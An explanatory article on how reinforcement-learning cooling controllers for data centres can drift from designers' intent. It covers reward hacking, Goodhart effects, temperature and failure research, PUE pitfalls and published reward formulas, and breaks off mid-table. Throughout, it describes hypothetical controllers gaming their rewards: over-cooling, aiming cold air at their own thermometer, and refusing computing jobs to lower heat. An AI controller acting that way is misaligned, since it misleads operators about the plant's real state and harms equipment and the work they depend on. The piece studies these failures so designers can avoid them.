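# Cooling systems that optimise a proxy: how reward-driven behaviour drifts from designers' intent

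## Proxies, rewards and how a cooling controller learns

A cooling controller sets how hard a building's fans, pumps and refrigeration machines work to remove heat. Engineers have mostly written its rules by hand. In a newer approach, designers supply a numerical score and a program searches for rules that raise it. The score is nearly always a proxy for the real goal. The operators of a data centre, a building full of computers, want machines that work at a reasonable cost. No instrument measures that directly, so they score something related that can be measured, usually a temperature or an energy figure. Problems start when the program keeps raising the score after higher scores have stopped bringing the operators closer to their goal.

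In a simple thought experiment, a controller cools a machine room and earns more reward for every degree that the reading on the room's only thermometer falls. At first the room is too warm, so cooling it helps the servers. But the score doesn't mark the point where the room is cold enough. A controller that keeps finding improvements ends up running every cooling unit at full power all year, because 50°F scores better than 51°F. The score doesn't include the electricity bill or the water that condenses on cold metal. If the controller can also steer air, it can lower the reading faster by aiming a cold stream at the thermometer than by cooling the whole room, and it loses no reward if servers in the far corner stay hot. This behaviour doesn't require malice, only a score like this and enough searching. No published case has surfaced of a learned controller in a working plant doing harm this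 way.

The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity the controller optimises in its place, here the thermometer reading. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call these the ideal and the design specification, and add a "revealed specification" for what the system does. *Drift* is behaviour that keeps improving the proxy but no longer serves the true objective, or even harms it.

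*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some ordinary way of acting. In the machine room, the ordinary way might be to follow the old hand-written rules, under which low readings and healthy servers did go together. Optimising the reading can break that correlation and leave the operators worse off than they were under the old rules.

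### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains it with a thermostat that controls a heater, but the example works just as well for cooling.

The target is 70°F. At each step the controller observes the temperature, say 75°F, and switches the cooling on or off. The temperature then changes according to the room's physics, which the controller cannot alter. A *reward function*, the formula that scores each step, returns 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then adjusts the *policy*, the rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does, to increase reward over time. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds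 it settles on a sensible rule, such as turning the cooling on above 70°F and off below.

What the algorithm maximises is the expected total of future rewards, with later ones marked down:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Damage that takes many steps to appear therefore counts for little, even when the reward formula includes it.

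Lambert's formula has a ceiling. A reading of 69°F gets no more reward than 70°F, so a controller that learns from it gains nothing by freezing the room. If the reward is instead r = −T, where T is the reading, the same algorithm with the same updates does freeze the room. The version with a ceiling is still a proxy, because it leaves out electricity. A designer might include it by using r = −T − wP, where P is the power draw in kilowatts and w is a *penalty weight*, which sets how much power counts relative to temperature. At w = 0.1, ten kilowatts count as much as one degree, so cooling by another degree raises the reward whenever it takes less than ten kilowatts. At w = 1, it must take less than one kilowatt. Whether 0.1 is the right weight depends on how much a degree of cooling benefits the servers, which the formula doesn't measure.

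A *constraint* is a limit the controller must respect no matter how much breaking it would raise the score, such as a rule that the air supply never goes below 64°F. A penalty only subtracts from the score, so a controller will still break a limit if it gains more than the penalty takes away.

### What there is to control

A real plant has far more than one switch. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which their fans push out as warm air. Air handlers pull that air across coils of pipe that carry chilled water, and blow it back cool. The warmed water returns to the chillers, refrigeration machines whose compressors move its heat into a separate loop of water. That loop runs to the cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat into the outside air. Each piece of equipment has a *setpoint*, a target value such as 45°F for the chilled water, and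 a simple local circuit holds it by opening valves or speeding up fans. A learned controller often chooses the setpoints and leaves those circuits to hold them. Colder chilled water lets the air handlers' fans slow down but makes the compressors work harder, so a score that covers only one stage can improve while the plant as a whole does worse.

### Gaming, hacking and tampering

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. The frozen machine room would be an example, as was a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The controller that froze the machine room would have optimised its objective successfully.

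When the objective is a reward function, researchers call the same thing *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth the same to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

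The safe cases disappear once policies can choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two formulas is constant and so scores all policies equally. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation, so it is a linear function of those frequencies. When two non-constant functions of this kind rank policies differently, some change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

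This standard is demanding, and it is easy to read too much into a failure to meet it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the trained policy does well, badly or disastrously. Some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward while worsening the intended outcome, but training may never make that change.

*Reward tampering* means raising the score by interfering with the sensor or process that produces it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues divide it into tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its code, and tampering with the information that reaches it. Their hypothetical example of the second kind is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

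The cold stream aimed at the thermometer counts as tampering under the test that Everitt and colleagues apply, even though the thermometer works properly and the air touching it is cold. Their test is whether the agent has changed how its observations relate to the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. They also count holding a picture in front of a camera as tampering, although the camera accurately records what is in front of it. Freezing the whole room is not tampering by this test, because the reading still tracks the room's temperature.

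Researchers don't agree on how to classify tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary between tampering and other gaming somewhat imprecise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies it under wrongly learned goals instead. The first classification suits cooling better, because a controller whose reward is the thermometer reading can end up interfering with the thermometer without having learned a wrong goal.

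### Failures that resemble drift

A machine room can freeze or overheat for reasons unrelated to drift. Suppose the thermometer sticks at 90°F. The controller cools without pause and the room freezes, but replacing the thermometer fixes the problem. Rudner and Toner note more generally that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm through some other failure.

A poorly trained controller lets the temperature swing and earns a low reward, and further training should improve both the reward and the cooling. When a controller has drifted from its designers' intent, its reward is very high but further training tends to make the cooling worse, so an operator who watches only the reward will see nothing wrong.

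A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it is harder to distinguish. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

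*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as one in which a system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. The paper describes a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When its view of the world was flipped upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which the paper counts as ordinary breakage. When the guide took the wrong order, the program followed it expertly and accumulated penalties. A cooling controller could fail in the same way. If it trained in a building where the heat always peaked in mid-afternoon, it might learn to cool by the clock, and keep doing so after the heavy computing moved to the night. A correct reward would then fall, which distinguishes this failure from drift, where the reward keeps climbing.

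The diagnosis matters because different faults need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans ahead using a model of its surroundings. Improving that model should reduce blunders, but if the system rates its plans by a biased measure, a better model can make it more effective at the wrong thing. In the machine room, better airflow forecasts would likewise only make the room colder sooner.

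### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle behind drift, observing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

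*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Selecting for an extreme measurement also selects for error in the same direction, so of forty thermometers in a hall, the one with the lowest reading probably reads a little low. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think it is the easiest of the four failures to overcome, since statistics can correct for an error of known size. The two claims are compatible, but the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that bell-shaped errors do only slight damage. If the errors have a thick enough tail compared with the goal's, then among the top scores, higher scores go with worse outcomes.

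*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Cooler air was good for the servers at every temperature the operators had tried, but below that range water began to condense. The measuring instrument can also be at fault. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read low in winds beyond their design limits.

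In *causal* failure, intervening on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Low thermometer readings went with cool servers because the same cold air reached both. Chilling only the thermometer lowers the reading but leaves the servers hot.

*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with other goals, such as a contractor on a bonus for low readings who moves the thermometer into the cold-air duct. A learned controller that aims cold air at its own thermometer is hard to classify as either causal or adversarial. If it is treated as the designers' tool, it has made a causal mistake on their behalf. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, would call it adversarial, a label they apply whenever a trained policy actively manipulates its proxy. The label affects the remedy, because moving the thermometer fixes a causal mistake but won't stop an adversary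 from looking for a way round the new position.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. In small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees, the researchers blended a true reward with a second, random one to make proxies at varying distances from it, then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their explanation is again geometric. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and optimising the proxy means moving through it in a direction that increases the proxy reward. At first this usually increases the true reward as well. When the path hits a face of the solid it has to turn, and the new direction can reduce the true reward while still increasing the proxy.

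So about four in five of their experiments showed no such fall. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure depends on how they built the proxies and is not an estimate of the odds for a cooling plant.

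## What low temperature protects and what the efficiency ratio leaves out

Machine-room operators optimised temperature readings long before learned controllers did. They treated cold air as a proxy for healthy machines, and many kept their rooms colder than the machines needed. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) puts the typical setting at 20 to 22°C, with some rooms as cold as 13°C. Operators had little data on how heat affected equipment in service, so they often followed the manufacturers' cautious advice.

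That caution had a theory behind it. Reliability models built on the Arrhenius equation from chemistry predict that failure rates rise exponentially with temperature, roughly doubling with every 10 to 15°C. If that held in real machine rooms, a room at 13°C would have about half the failures of one at 25°C, which might justify the cost of the extra cooling.

### Temperature and equipment failure

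Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, followed more than 100,000 consumer-grade disks at Google from December 2005 to August 2006. They recorded the temperature from each drive's sensor every few minutes, discarding some readings, including a few that were impossibly high. They counted a disk as failed when someone replaced it during a repair. Cooler disks failed more often than warmer ones. Higher temperatures were associated with more failures only at the top of the temperature range, most clearly among disks three and four years old.

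El-Sayed and colleagues revisited the question using later Google data, covering about 272,000 disks of five models in 19 data centres between January 2007 and May 2009. In four of the five models, failures rose with temperature, but the rise was slow and linear up to 50°C, measured inside the drive. In a typical month 0.1 to 0.2% of disks failed, and each extra degree added about a thousandth of a percentage point. At that slope, ten degrees of warming would raise a monthly rate of 0.15% to about 0.16%, whereas a rate that doubled every ten degrees would reach 0.3%.

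El-Sayed and colleagues suspect that cold did not harm the disks in the first study, and that the result came from mixing drive models together. If one model ran cool and broke often, its failures would cluster at low temperatures even if cold had harmed no individual disk. Pinheiro and colleagues had written that the mix of models did not significantly affect their results, but they kept the breakdown by model confidential. El-Sayed and colleagues had different disks from a different period, so they could not settle the matter directly. Their study is still the better guide because it plots each model separately, and neither study gives an operator much reason to run a room at 13°C.

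Combining data from different data centres can also create misleading trends in memory errors. On one of Google's server platforms, uncorrectable memory errors seemed to become rarer as temperature rose, and on another they seemed to become more common. When El-Sayed and colleagues analysed each data centre separately, both trends mostly disappeared. They also found no sign that hotter servers at Los Alamos National Laboratory broke down more often, although this data set was smaller and the uncertainty larger. For most of the Los Alamos clusters they had no temperature readings and used a server's height in the rack as a proxy, because the top ran about 4°C warmer than the bottom.

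Temperature swings seemed to matter more than average temperature. In the one Los Alamos cluster with direct measurements, servers whose temperature varied most had significantly more outages, while hot and cold servers did equally well. In Google's disks, unreadable sectors were also linked more consistently to variation in temperature than to the average. A controller rewarded for a low average could therefore let the temperature swing and do more damage than a steady warm room would, without losing any reward.

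A rougher test supports the same conclusion. In 2008 Intel ran 450 servers in an air-conditioned space and another 450 on unfiltered outside air, at temperatures from 17.7 to 33.3°C and with no humidity control. Data Center Dynamics' *Why aren't data centers hotter?* reports that after ten months the failure rate on outside air was only two percent higher, and that Intel had saved 67 percent of the power.

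A cold room gives staff more time to act if the cooling fails, because servers take longer to reach the temperature at which they shut themselves down. A low average temperature also protects machines in the hotter parts of an uneven room. Across the data centres that El-Sayed and colleagues examined, the hottest 5% of machines ran more than 5°C above the typical one, and the hottest 1% ran more than 8 to 10°C above it. An operator can reasonably choose 21°C to protect the hottest part of the room, although better airflow might do this for less money.

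### What cold air costs

El-Sayed and colleagues cite estimates that each degree the temperature is raised saves 2 to 5% of energy use. Microsoft reported saving $250,000 a year at one Silicon Valley site by raising the temperature two to four degrees.

Cold air also causes trouble with moisture. When air at 24°C and 50% relative humidity cools to 18°C without losing any water vapour, its relative humidity rises to about 72%. At roughly 13°C the vapour starts to condense. In a well-run plant this happens on the cooling coils, which use part of their capacity to condense it, but in a badly run plant it can happen on any metal that is cold enough.

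Humidity can damage equipment well before water condenses. Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021) describes research into how polluting gases and high humidity together corrode copper and silver. In response, ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose temperature guidelines most of the industry follows, recommends no more than 70% relative humidity in clean air and 50% where tests show too much corrosion.

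### The recommended ranges

ASHRAE recommended 20 to 25°C in its first guidelines and later widened the range. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) reproduces the 2021 figures for the air entering a server. Upsite gives the upper limits for H1, a class ASHRAE added in 2021 for densely packed air-cooled machines.

| Equipment class | Recommended | Allowable |
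|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18–27°C | 15–32°C |
| A2 | 18–27°C | 10–35°C |
| A3 | 18–27°C | 5–40°C |
| A4 | 18–27°C | 5–45°C |
| H1 | up to 22°C | up to 25°C |

Manufacturers test that their equipment works across the allowable range, but they don't promise that it will last there. The recommended range is meant for everyday running. According to Data Center Dynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, to which two ASHRAE subcommittee chairs contributed, ASHRAE chose the recommended range mainly for reliability, but also considered noise, the extra power that servers draw in warm air, and a buffer for short cooling failures.

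The H1 limits are lower because denser machines produce more heat while their chips tolerate about the same maximum temperature as before. An operator who learned from the older studies that warm air was harmless and ran H1 equipment at 27°C would exceed even its allowable range.

Newer AI hardware is moving from air cooling to liquid cooling. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, part of a framework from June 2026, gives 40 to 100 kW as a common load for a rack of AI processors, against 5 to 10 kW for an older rack, and recommends liquid cooling for the densest. ASHRAE names its classes for liquid-cooled equipment after the warmest water they allow, from W17 to W45, with W+ above that. To comply, equipment must run at full speed at every temperature in its class. Upsite reports that several manufacturers were designing for water at about 40°C. That temperature can therefore be normal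 for water entering a liquid-cooled rack, even though it can be an emergency for air entering an air-cooled one.

These classes specify what the hardware should tolerate, not how often it fails. The field data from Google and Los Alamos come from much older machines, so they can't supply its failure rate.

### A machine room rewarded for low readings

A small model shows where the preference for cold leads once a controller pursues it without limit. Suppose that cooling a room takes 40 kW at 24°C and 4% more for each degree lower, which is within the range of estimates above. The equipment is equally safe anywhere from 18 to 27°C, and the plant can't cool the room below 12°C. At temperature T the cooling power in kilowatts is

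P = 40 × 1.04^(24 − T).

Under the earlier reward of −T, which gives one point for every degree of cooling, the controller settles at 12°C, where cooling takes about 64 kW. The extra 24 kW uses about 210,000 kWh a year, which costs about $25,000 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling below 27°C raises the operators' bill without adding safety, and temperatures below 18°C are outside the safe range.

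An obvious fix is to add the earlier power penalty, which makes the reward −T − wP. Each further degree of cooling increases power use by about 4%, and the controller stops lowering the temperature when the penalty for that extra power equals the one point gained from the cooling. The temperature at which it stops depends heavily on w.

| Penalty weight w | Room settles at | Cooling power |
|---|---|---|
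| 0.1 | 12°C (plant's limit) | 64 kW |
| 0.5 | 17.8°C | 51 kW |
| 0.6 | 22.5°C | 42 kW |
| 0.7 | 26.4°C | 36 kW |
| 1.0 | 35.5°C | 25 kW |

Only weights between about 0.50 and 0.72 keep the room in the safe range. A designer could find 0.6 by trial, but that weight is specific to this plant. If each degree of cooling adds 2% to energy use, the low end of the published estimates, instead of 4%, the same weight returns the room to 12°C. If each degree adds 5%, the room settles slightly above 27°C.

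The controller may also be able to lower the temperature reading without providing more cooling. If it can delay or refuse computing jobs, the servers use less electricity and give off less heat, so the temperature falls. The reading is then accurate, but the servers are cooler because they are doing less work. If the controller can direct air, it can chill the few litres around the sensor. This is the tampering described earlier, and a comparison with the servers' own thermometers would expose it.

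A designer who saw the frozen room and added a power penalty would discourage overcooling but strengthen the incentive for these other two failures, which are harder to see. Idle servers need less cooling, so dropping their work improves both terms of the reward. Chilling a small pocket of air takes far less power than chilling a room.

### When energy is the objective and temperature the limit

The operators could swap the roles of temperature and power, rewarding the controller for using less power and requiring every temperature reading to stay at or below 27°C. Cooling the room below 27°C would then reduce the reward, so the room would warm to the limit and stay there, at a cooling power of about 36 kW.

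In this model that is the best possible result, because the equipment is as safe at 27°C as at 20°C. Van Geet and Sickinger give human operators similar advice. They recommend raising the supply air temperature in small steps until the most demanding server's intake is as near 27°C as possible, and suggest a setpoint of 25 to 26°C to leave room for error.

However, the danger now is that the room gets too hot. When the controller's objective was low readings, a thermometer that read two degrees too low made little difference, since the room was far colder than it needed to be. Now that temperature is a limit rather than the objective, the same fault holds the room at 29°C all year. An error in the limit matters just as much. If the operators apply an A-class limit to H1 servers, the controller will run them too hot for as long as it is in charge.

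Which temperature the operators limit also matters. If they limit only the room's average, and intake air varies as much as the machine temperatures that El-Sayed and colleagues measured, some servers in a room held at 27°C take in air at 35°C or more. Van Geet and Sickinger recommend controlling the temperature of the air entering the equipment rather than the air returning from it. They also describe the Rack Cooling Index, a score that is 100% only if no intake is above the recommended range, and that falls as more intakes exceed the range or exceed it by more.

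Swapping the roles doesn't prevent the other exploits. The controller can still raise its reward by refusing work, because idle servers need less cooling. It can also do so by chilling the air around the sensor, which keeps the reading below the limit while the rest of the room warms past it.

The arrangement is still better than rewarding low temperatures, at least for equipment like the disks and servers in the older studies, where running a few degrees warmer did little harm. Its main drawback is that a room always at its upper temperature limit has no margin left, which gives staff the least time to respond when a chiller stops.

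### Power usage effectiveness

When energy is the objective, the usual choice of measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Google has used as a training target. PUE is the energy a data centre uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean all the electricity went to the computers and none to cooling, lighting or losses in the power supply. Van Geet and Sickinger give 1.6 as an average and below 1.1 for the most efficient sites.

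PUE measures how much energy the supporting equipment uses relative to the computing equipment, but operators often read it as the efficiency of the whole building. The difference matters most for the fans inside the servers. They cool the machines, as the building's own fans do, but PUE counts their power as computing because they draw it through the server.

Suppose the computing equipment uses 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for server fans, and everything else uses 200 kW. If the operators let the room warm up, the cooling plant works less and this 200 kW overhead drops to 160 kW, but the server fans speed up and use 100 kW.

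| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, without fans | 950 kW | 950 kW |
| Server fans | 50 kW | 100 kW |
| Overhead | 200 kW | 160 kW |
| Total | 1,200 kW | 1,210 kW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The PUE has improved even though the building uses 10 kW more to do the same work. If the operators counted server fans as overhead, the ratio would worsen from 1.26 to 1.27.

PUE equals 1 plus overhead divided by computing power, so it falls whenever computing power grows proportionally faster than overhead, even if the extra computing power is wasted. If idle servers draw an extra 50 kW and removing their heat takes another 5 kW, total power rises from 1,200 to 1,255 kW while PUE dips just below 1.20. If the operators instead replace old servers with efficient ones, computing might fall from 1,000 to 800 kW and overhead from 200 to 180 kW. This would save 220 kW but worsen PUE to 1.23.

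Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a small increase in speed takes much more power. In an example from Van Geet and Sickinger, a server's fans run 30% faster when its intake air warms from 25 to 33°C. Since 1.3³ is about 2.2, fan power more than doubles. They add that in most cases the savings on cooling are still much larger than this increase.

El-Sayed and colleagues measured the server's side of this trade-off. They ran a range of workloads on a Dell PowerEdge R710, a common model at the time, while raising the temperature in a heat chamber. The server's power draw stayed flat up to 30°C, rose by as much as 50% between 30 and 40°C, and then levelled off. Fan speed rose and levelled off at the same temperatures. Current leaking through the chips would have kept growing as they warmed, so the researchers attributed most of the increase in power to the fans.

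For a room full of that server, warming from 20 to 27°C would save cooling energy without increasing fan power. Going well past 30°C could add far more server power than it saves in cooling. If computing power in the example rose by 50%, the servers would draw 500 kW more, and even eliminating all 200 kW of overhead would not offset the increase. The PUE would still improve. The experiment tested only one server in a chamber, so it shows how the effect arises and roughly where it starts, but not how a whole site's total power use would change.

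Much of that fan power was probably unnecessary. The fans sped up at the same room temperature whatever the server's workload, even when it was idle and its processor and memory were only at 25 to 30°C. Memory is typically rated for up to 95°C. The fan speed depended on the temperature of the surrounding air, a proxy for chip temperature, and El-Sayed and colleagues think better control could avoid a significant part of the increase in fan power.

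ASHRAE's 2026 framework still recommends PUE as a control target, tracked in near real time, but alongside measures of water, carbon and how much work the servers do. The other measures guard against some of the failures above, since idle servers would show up in the utilisation figures. Water needs its own measure because a plant can often cut its electricity use by evaporating more water in its cooling towers. This lowers the PUE, and the extra water use appears only in a separate ratio, the litres used per kilowatt-hour of computing.

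## What the reward formula tells a controller to do in a simulated server room

In the machine-room model, the reward penalised the controller for using power, and raising the weight on that penalty from 0.5 to 0.7 warmed the room by almost nine degrees. Researchers who train cooling controllers also have to choose such weights, and when they publish them, anyone can calculate how many kilowatts count the same as one degree. The controller keeps cooling only while another degree of cooling takes less power than that.

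Three published rewards for simulated server rooms, one from 2018 and two from 2026, have very different rates. Two of them apply to the same building, a 491 m² data centre with two server rooms. The building is an example included with EnergyPlus, a program that simulates how buildings use energy.

### A bell-shaped reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a controller for this building at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo. The controller chose a temperature setpoint for each room, from 10 to 40°C, and the airflow from each room's fan.

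For a room d degrees from the target of 23.5°C, the controller received a reward of exp(−0.5d²), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 on the target. It lost 0.1 for every degree the room was outside a band from 23 to 24°C, and 1 for every 100 kW the whole building drew. Each kilowatt therefore reduced the reward by 0.01, so the exchange rate between temperature and power, in kilowatts per degree, is the slope of the temperature reward multiplied by 100.

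| Distance from target | Bell reward | One degree is worth, bell alone | With the band penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.61 | 61 kW | 71 kW |
| 2°C | 0.14 | 27 kW | 37 kW |
| 3°C | 0.01 | 3.3 kW | 13 kW |
| 4°C | 0.0003 | 0.13 kW | 10 kW |
| 5°C | 0.000004 | 0.002 kW | 10 kW |

Five degrees from the target, moving one degree closer raises the bell term only as much as saving about two watts would raise the reward. No real plant can cool a room by a degree with two watts of extra power. Suppose a further degree of cooling takes about 1.5 kW, roughly the figure in the machine-room model. With only the bell term and the power penalty, once the room is a little more than three degrees above the target, a small reduction in cooling raises the reward and makes the room hotter still. Below the target, the power penalty helps, because cooling less saves power and also brings the room back towards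 the target.

Even with the bell alone, the controller scores best by holding the room at the target. Doing so earns 1 at every step, which is worth 100 kW, so a controller that could already predict how its actions would affect the room and the score would cross the flat stretch to get there. A learning algorithm starts without that knowledge and has to follow small differences in score, but far from the target a slightly cooler room scores no better than a slightly warmer one. An untrained controller choosing setpoints between 10 and 40°C will spend much of its time in this flat region. Moriyama and colleagues added the band penalty because they recognised that the bell made recovery difficult. The penalty keeps growing however far the room temperature strays, so there is always a direction that improves the score.

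The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the bell-shaped term. With that sign, the target temperature would earn less reward than the temperatures around it, and reward would be highest about two and a half degrees to either side. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the text gives the term a maximum reward of 1 at the target and the trained controllers did hold temperatures near it. But the same error in the code would have produced a controller that avoided the target temperature.

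In the correct version, when a room is at 27°C, the top of the range that ASHRAE recommends for most servers, the bell adds almost nothing to the reward, and being three degrees above the band subtracts 0.3. The total is 1.3 lower than for a room on target, a difference equivalent to 130 kW. The whole building averaged 126 kW under its conventional controller, so letting one room reach 27°C would reduce the controller's reward even if it cut the building's power use to zero.

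The formula uses the temperature of the room's air, while ASHRAE's range is for air entering the servers, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the reward leaves the controller almost no room to trade temperature against power, although it appears to allow this. Moriyama and colleagues mention the comfort of human workers as one criterion for choosing the parameters, which may explain why the band is only one degree wide, a strange choice if the servers were the only concern.

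The trained controller still saved power. Moriyama and colleagues trained one version on a year of weather from each of three places (in California, Colorado and Florida) and tested it on those and two others. Average power fell 22%, from 126.2 to 98.3 kW, and 99.6% of the temperatures were between 22 and 25°C. Since the rooms stayed close to the target, most of the saving presumably came from holding much the same temperature more efficiently.

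A version trained only on San Francisco's weather saved 19% but kept just 88.2% of temperatures in that range. In California and Florida it held temperatures about as steady as the conventional controller, but in Colorado, Illinois and Virginia temperatures varied several times as much. Both versions had the same reward formula, so the worse temperature control came from narrow training, not drift.

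### A linear reward with a small coefficient

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, used the same building through Sinergym, an open-source package that connects EnergyPlus to reinforcement-learning programs. Their reward has no bell. Inside a band from 20 to 26°C, temperature costs nothing. Outside it, the penalty grows in a straight line:

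r = −αω(E/E_max) − β(1 − ω)(ΔT/T_max)

E is the power the cooling and ventilation equipment draws, and ΔT is the number of degrees outside the band, summed over the two rooms. E_max and T_max are constants that put the two terms on a common scale. ω sets the relative weight of the two terms, and α and β scale each term separately. Yang and colleagues set ω to 0.5, α to 1 and β to 0.005.

A weight of 0.5 looks like an even split, but β makes the temperature term 200 times smaller. With the numbers put in, the reward is

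r = −0.5(E/E_max) − 0.0025(ΔT/T_max).

Each degree outside the temperature band in one room lowers the reward by 0.0025/T_max, the same amount as using an extra 0.005 × E_max/T_max kilowatts of power.

Yang and colleagues define the reward without giving values for E_max and T_max, so converting its temperature penalty into kilowatts requires assumptions. If E_max is 100 kW and T_max is one degree, being one degree outside the band lowers the reward by the same amount as using an extra 0.5 kW. If T_max is ten degrees instead, the equivalent is 50 watts. Under IBM's reward, for the same building, each degree outside the band is equivalent to at least 10 kW. To match that, E_max would have to be 2,000 kW for every degree of T_max, which is hard to believe for a building that averaged about 126 kW in total.

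Whatever the two values are, when the two rooms are outside the band by a total of T_max, the penalty is the same as for using half a percent of maximum power. The name T_max suggests that this is about the largest deviation anyone expected.

The formula rewards letting the rooms overheat. In the machine-room model, warming the room from 26 to 27°C saves about 1.4 kW, while the penalty is equivalent to only 0.5 kW. The controller therefore earns a higher reward by warming the room, and by the same arithmetic it would keep warming it past 50°C, although such a simple model is not meaningful at temperatures that high.

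Yang and colleagues' controller used less energy than a rule-based one in every month of a simulated Chicago year, and they say it also had the smallest temperature violations of the controllers they compared. They chart the violations by month but don't state them in degrees in the text. Even the controller with the smallest violations could have been some way outside the temperature band, but nothing in the paper suggests that rooms reached 50°C.

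The most likely explanation is the controller's limited set of actions. At each step it chose heating and cooling setpoints from a fixed list that comes with Sinergym, and the same setpoints applied to both rooms. If the warmest option on the list keeps the rooms near 26°C, the controller can't save much power by letting them get warmer, however the reward weights power against temperature. The list would then be a constraint that the reward formula doesn't include. Another possible explanation is that the normalising constants are very different from what their names suggest.

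Anyone who copied this reward into IBM's version of the building, where the controller can choose any setpoint up to 40°C, would lose the protection of the list and might get the overheating that the arithmetic predicts. No one appears to have reported trying it. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) also uses the linear form, combining power and a temperature penalty in Sinergym's data centre, with a controller that sets the cooling and chilled-water temperatures directly.

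### A reward written by a language model

*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for data centres where operators often add servers or agree new temperature limits with customers. A language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes the reward, proposing five formulas in each round. The system trains trial controllers with each formula at the extremes of server numbers and temperature limits, measures their performance, and returns the results to the language model for another round. A second neural network then learns to produce a suitable controller for any case within those extremes.

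Li and colleagues print one generated reward as an example, without identifying it as the formula behind their results:

r = 1 − |T − target|/5 − 0.5 × P/100,000

The code then clips the result, so anything below −1 becomes −1 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The lower limit matters a great deal, but the upper limit has no effect because the formula can't exceed 1.

P is the combined power of the servers, air-conditioning units, chillers and pumps. The code doesn't state its unit, but watts are more plausible than kilowatts. If P were in kilowatts, a one-degree deviation from the target would affect the reward as much as 40 MW of power, and power use would scarcely matter. In watts, the equivalent is 40 kW, so the controller still gains almost nothing by leaving the target. Unlike the linear reward, this one has no band within which the temperature can vary freely.

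The reward is clipped at −1, so it stops falling when the room is far enough from the target temperature. At 100 kW the power term is −0.5, so the reward is 0.5 on target and falls by 0.2 with each degree away from it, reaching −1 at 7.5 degrees. With a target of 22°C, a room at 45°C scores the same as one at 29.5°C. Above 29.5°C, using more power doesn't lower the reward either, so the controller has no incentive to save energy or cool the room.

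The distance to this floor depends on how much power the building is using.

| Total power | Reward on target | Distance at which the reward reaches −1 |
|---|---|---|
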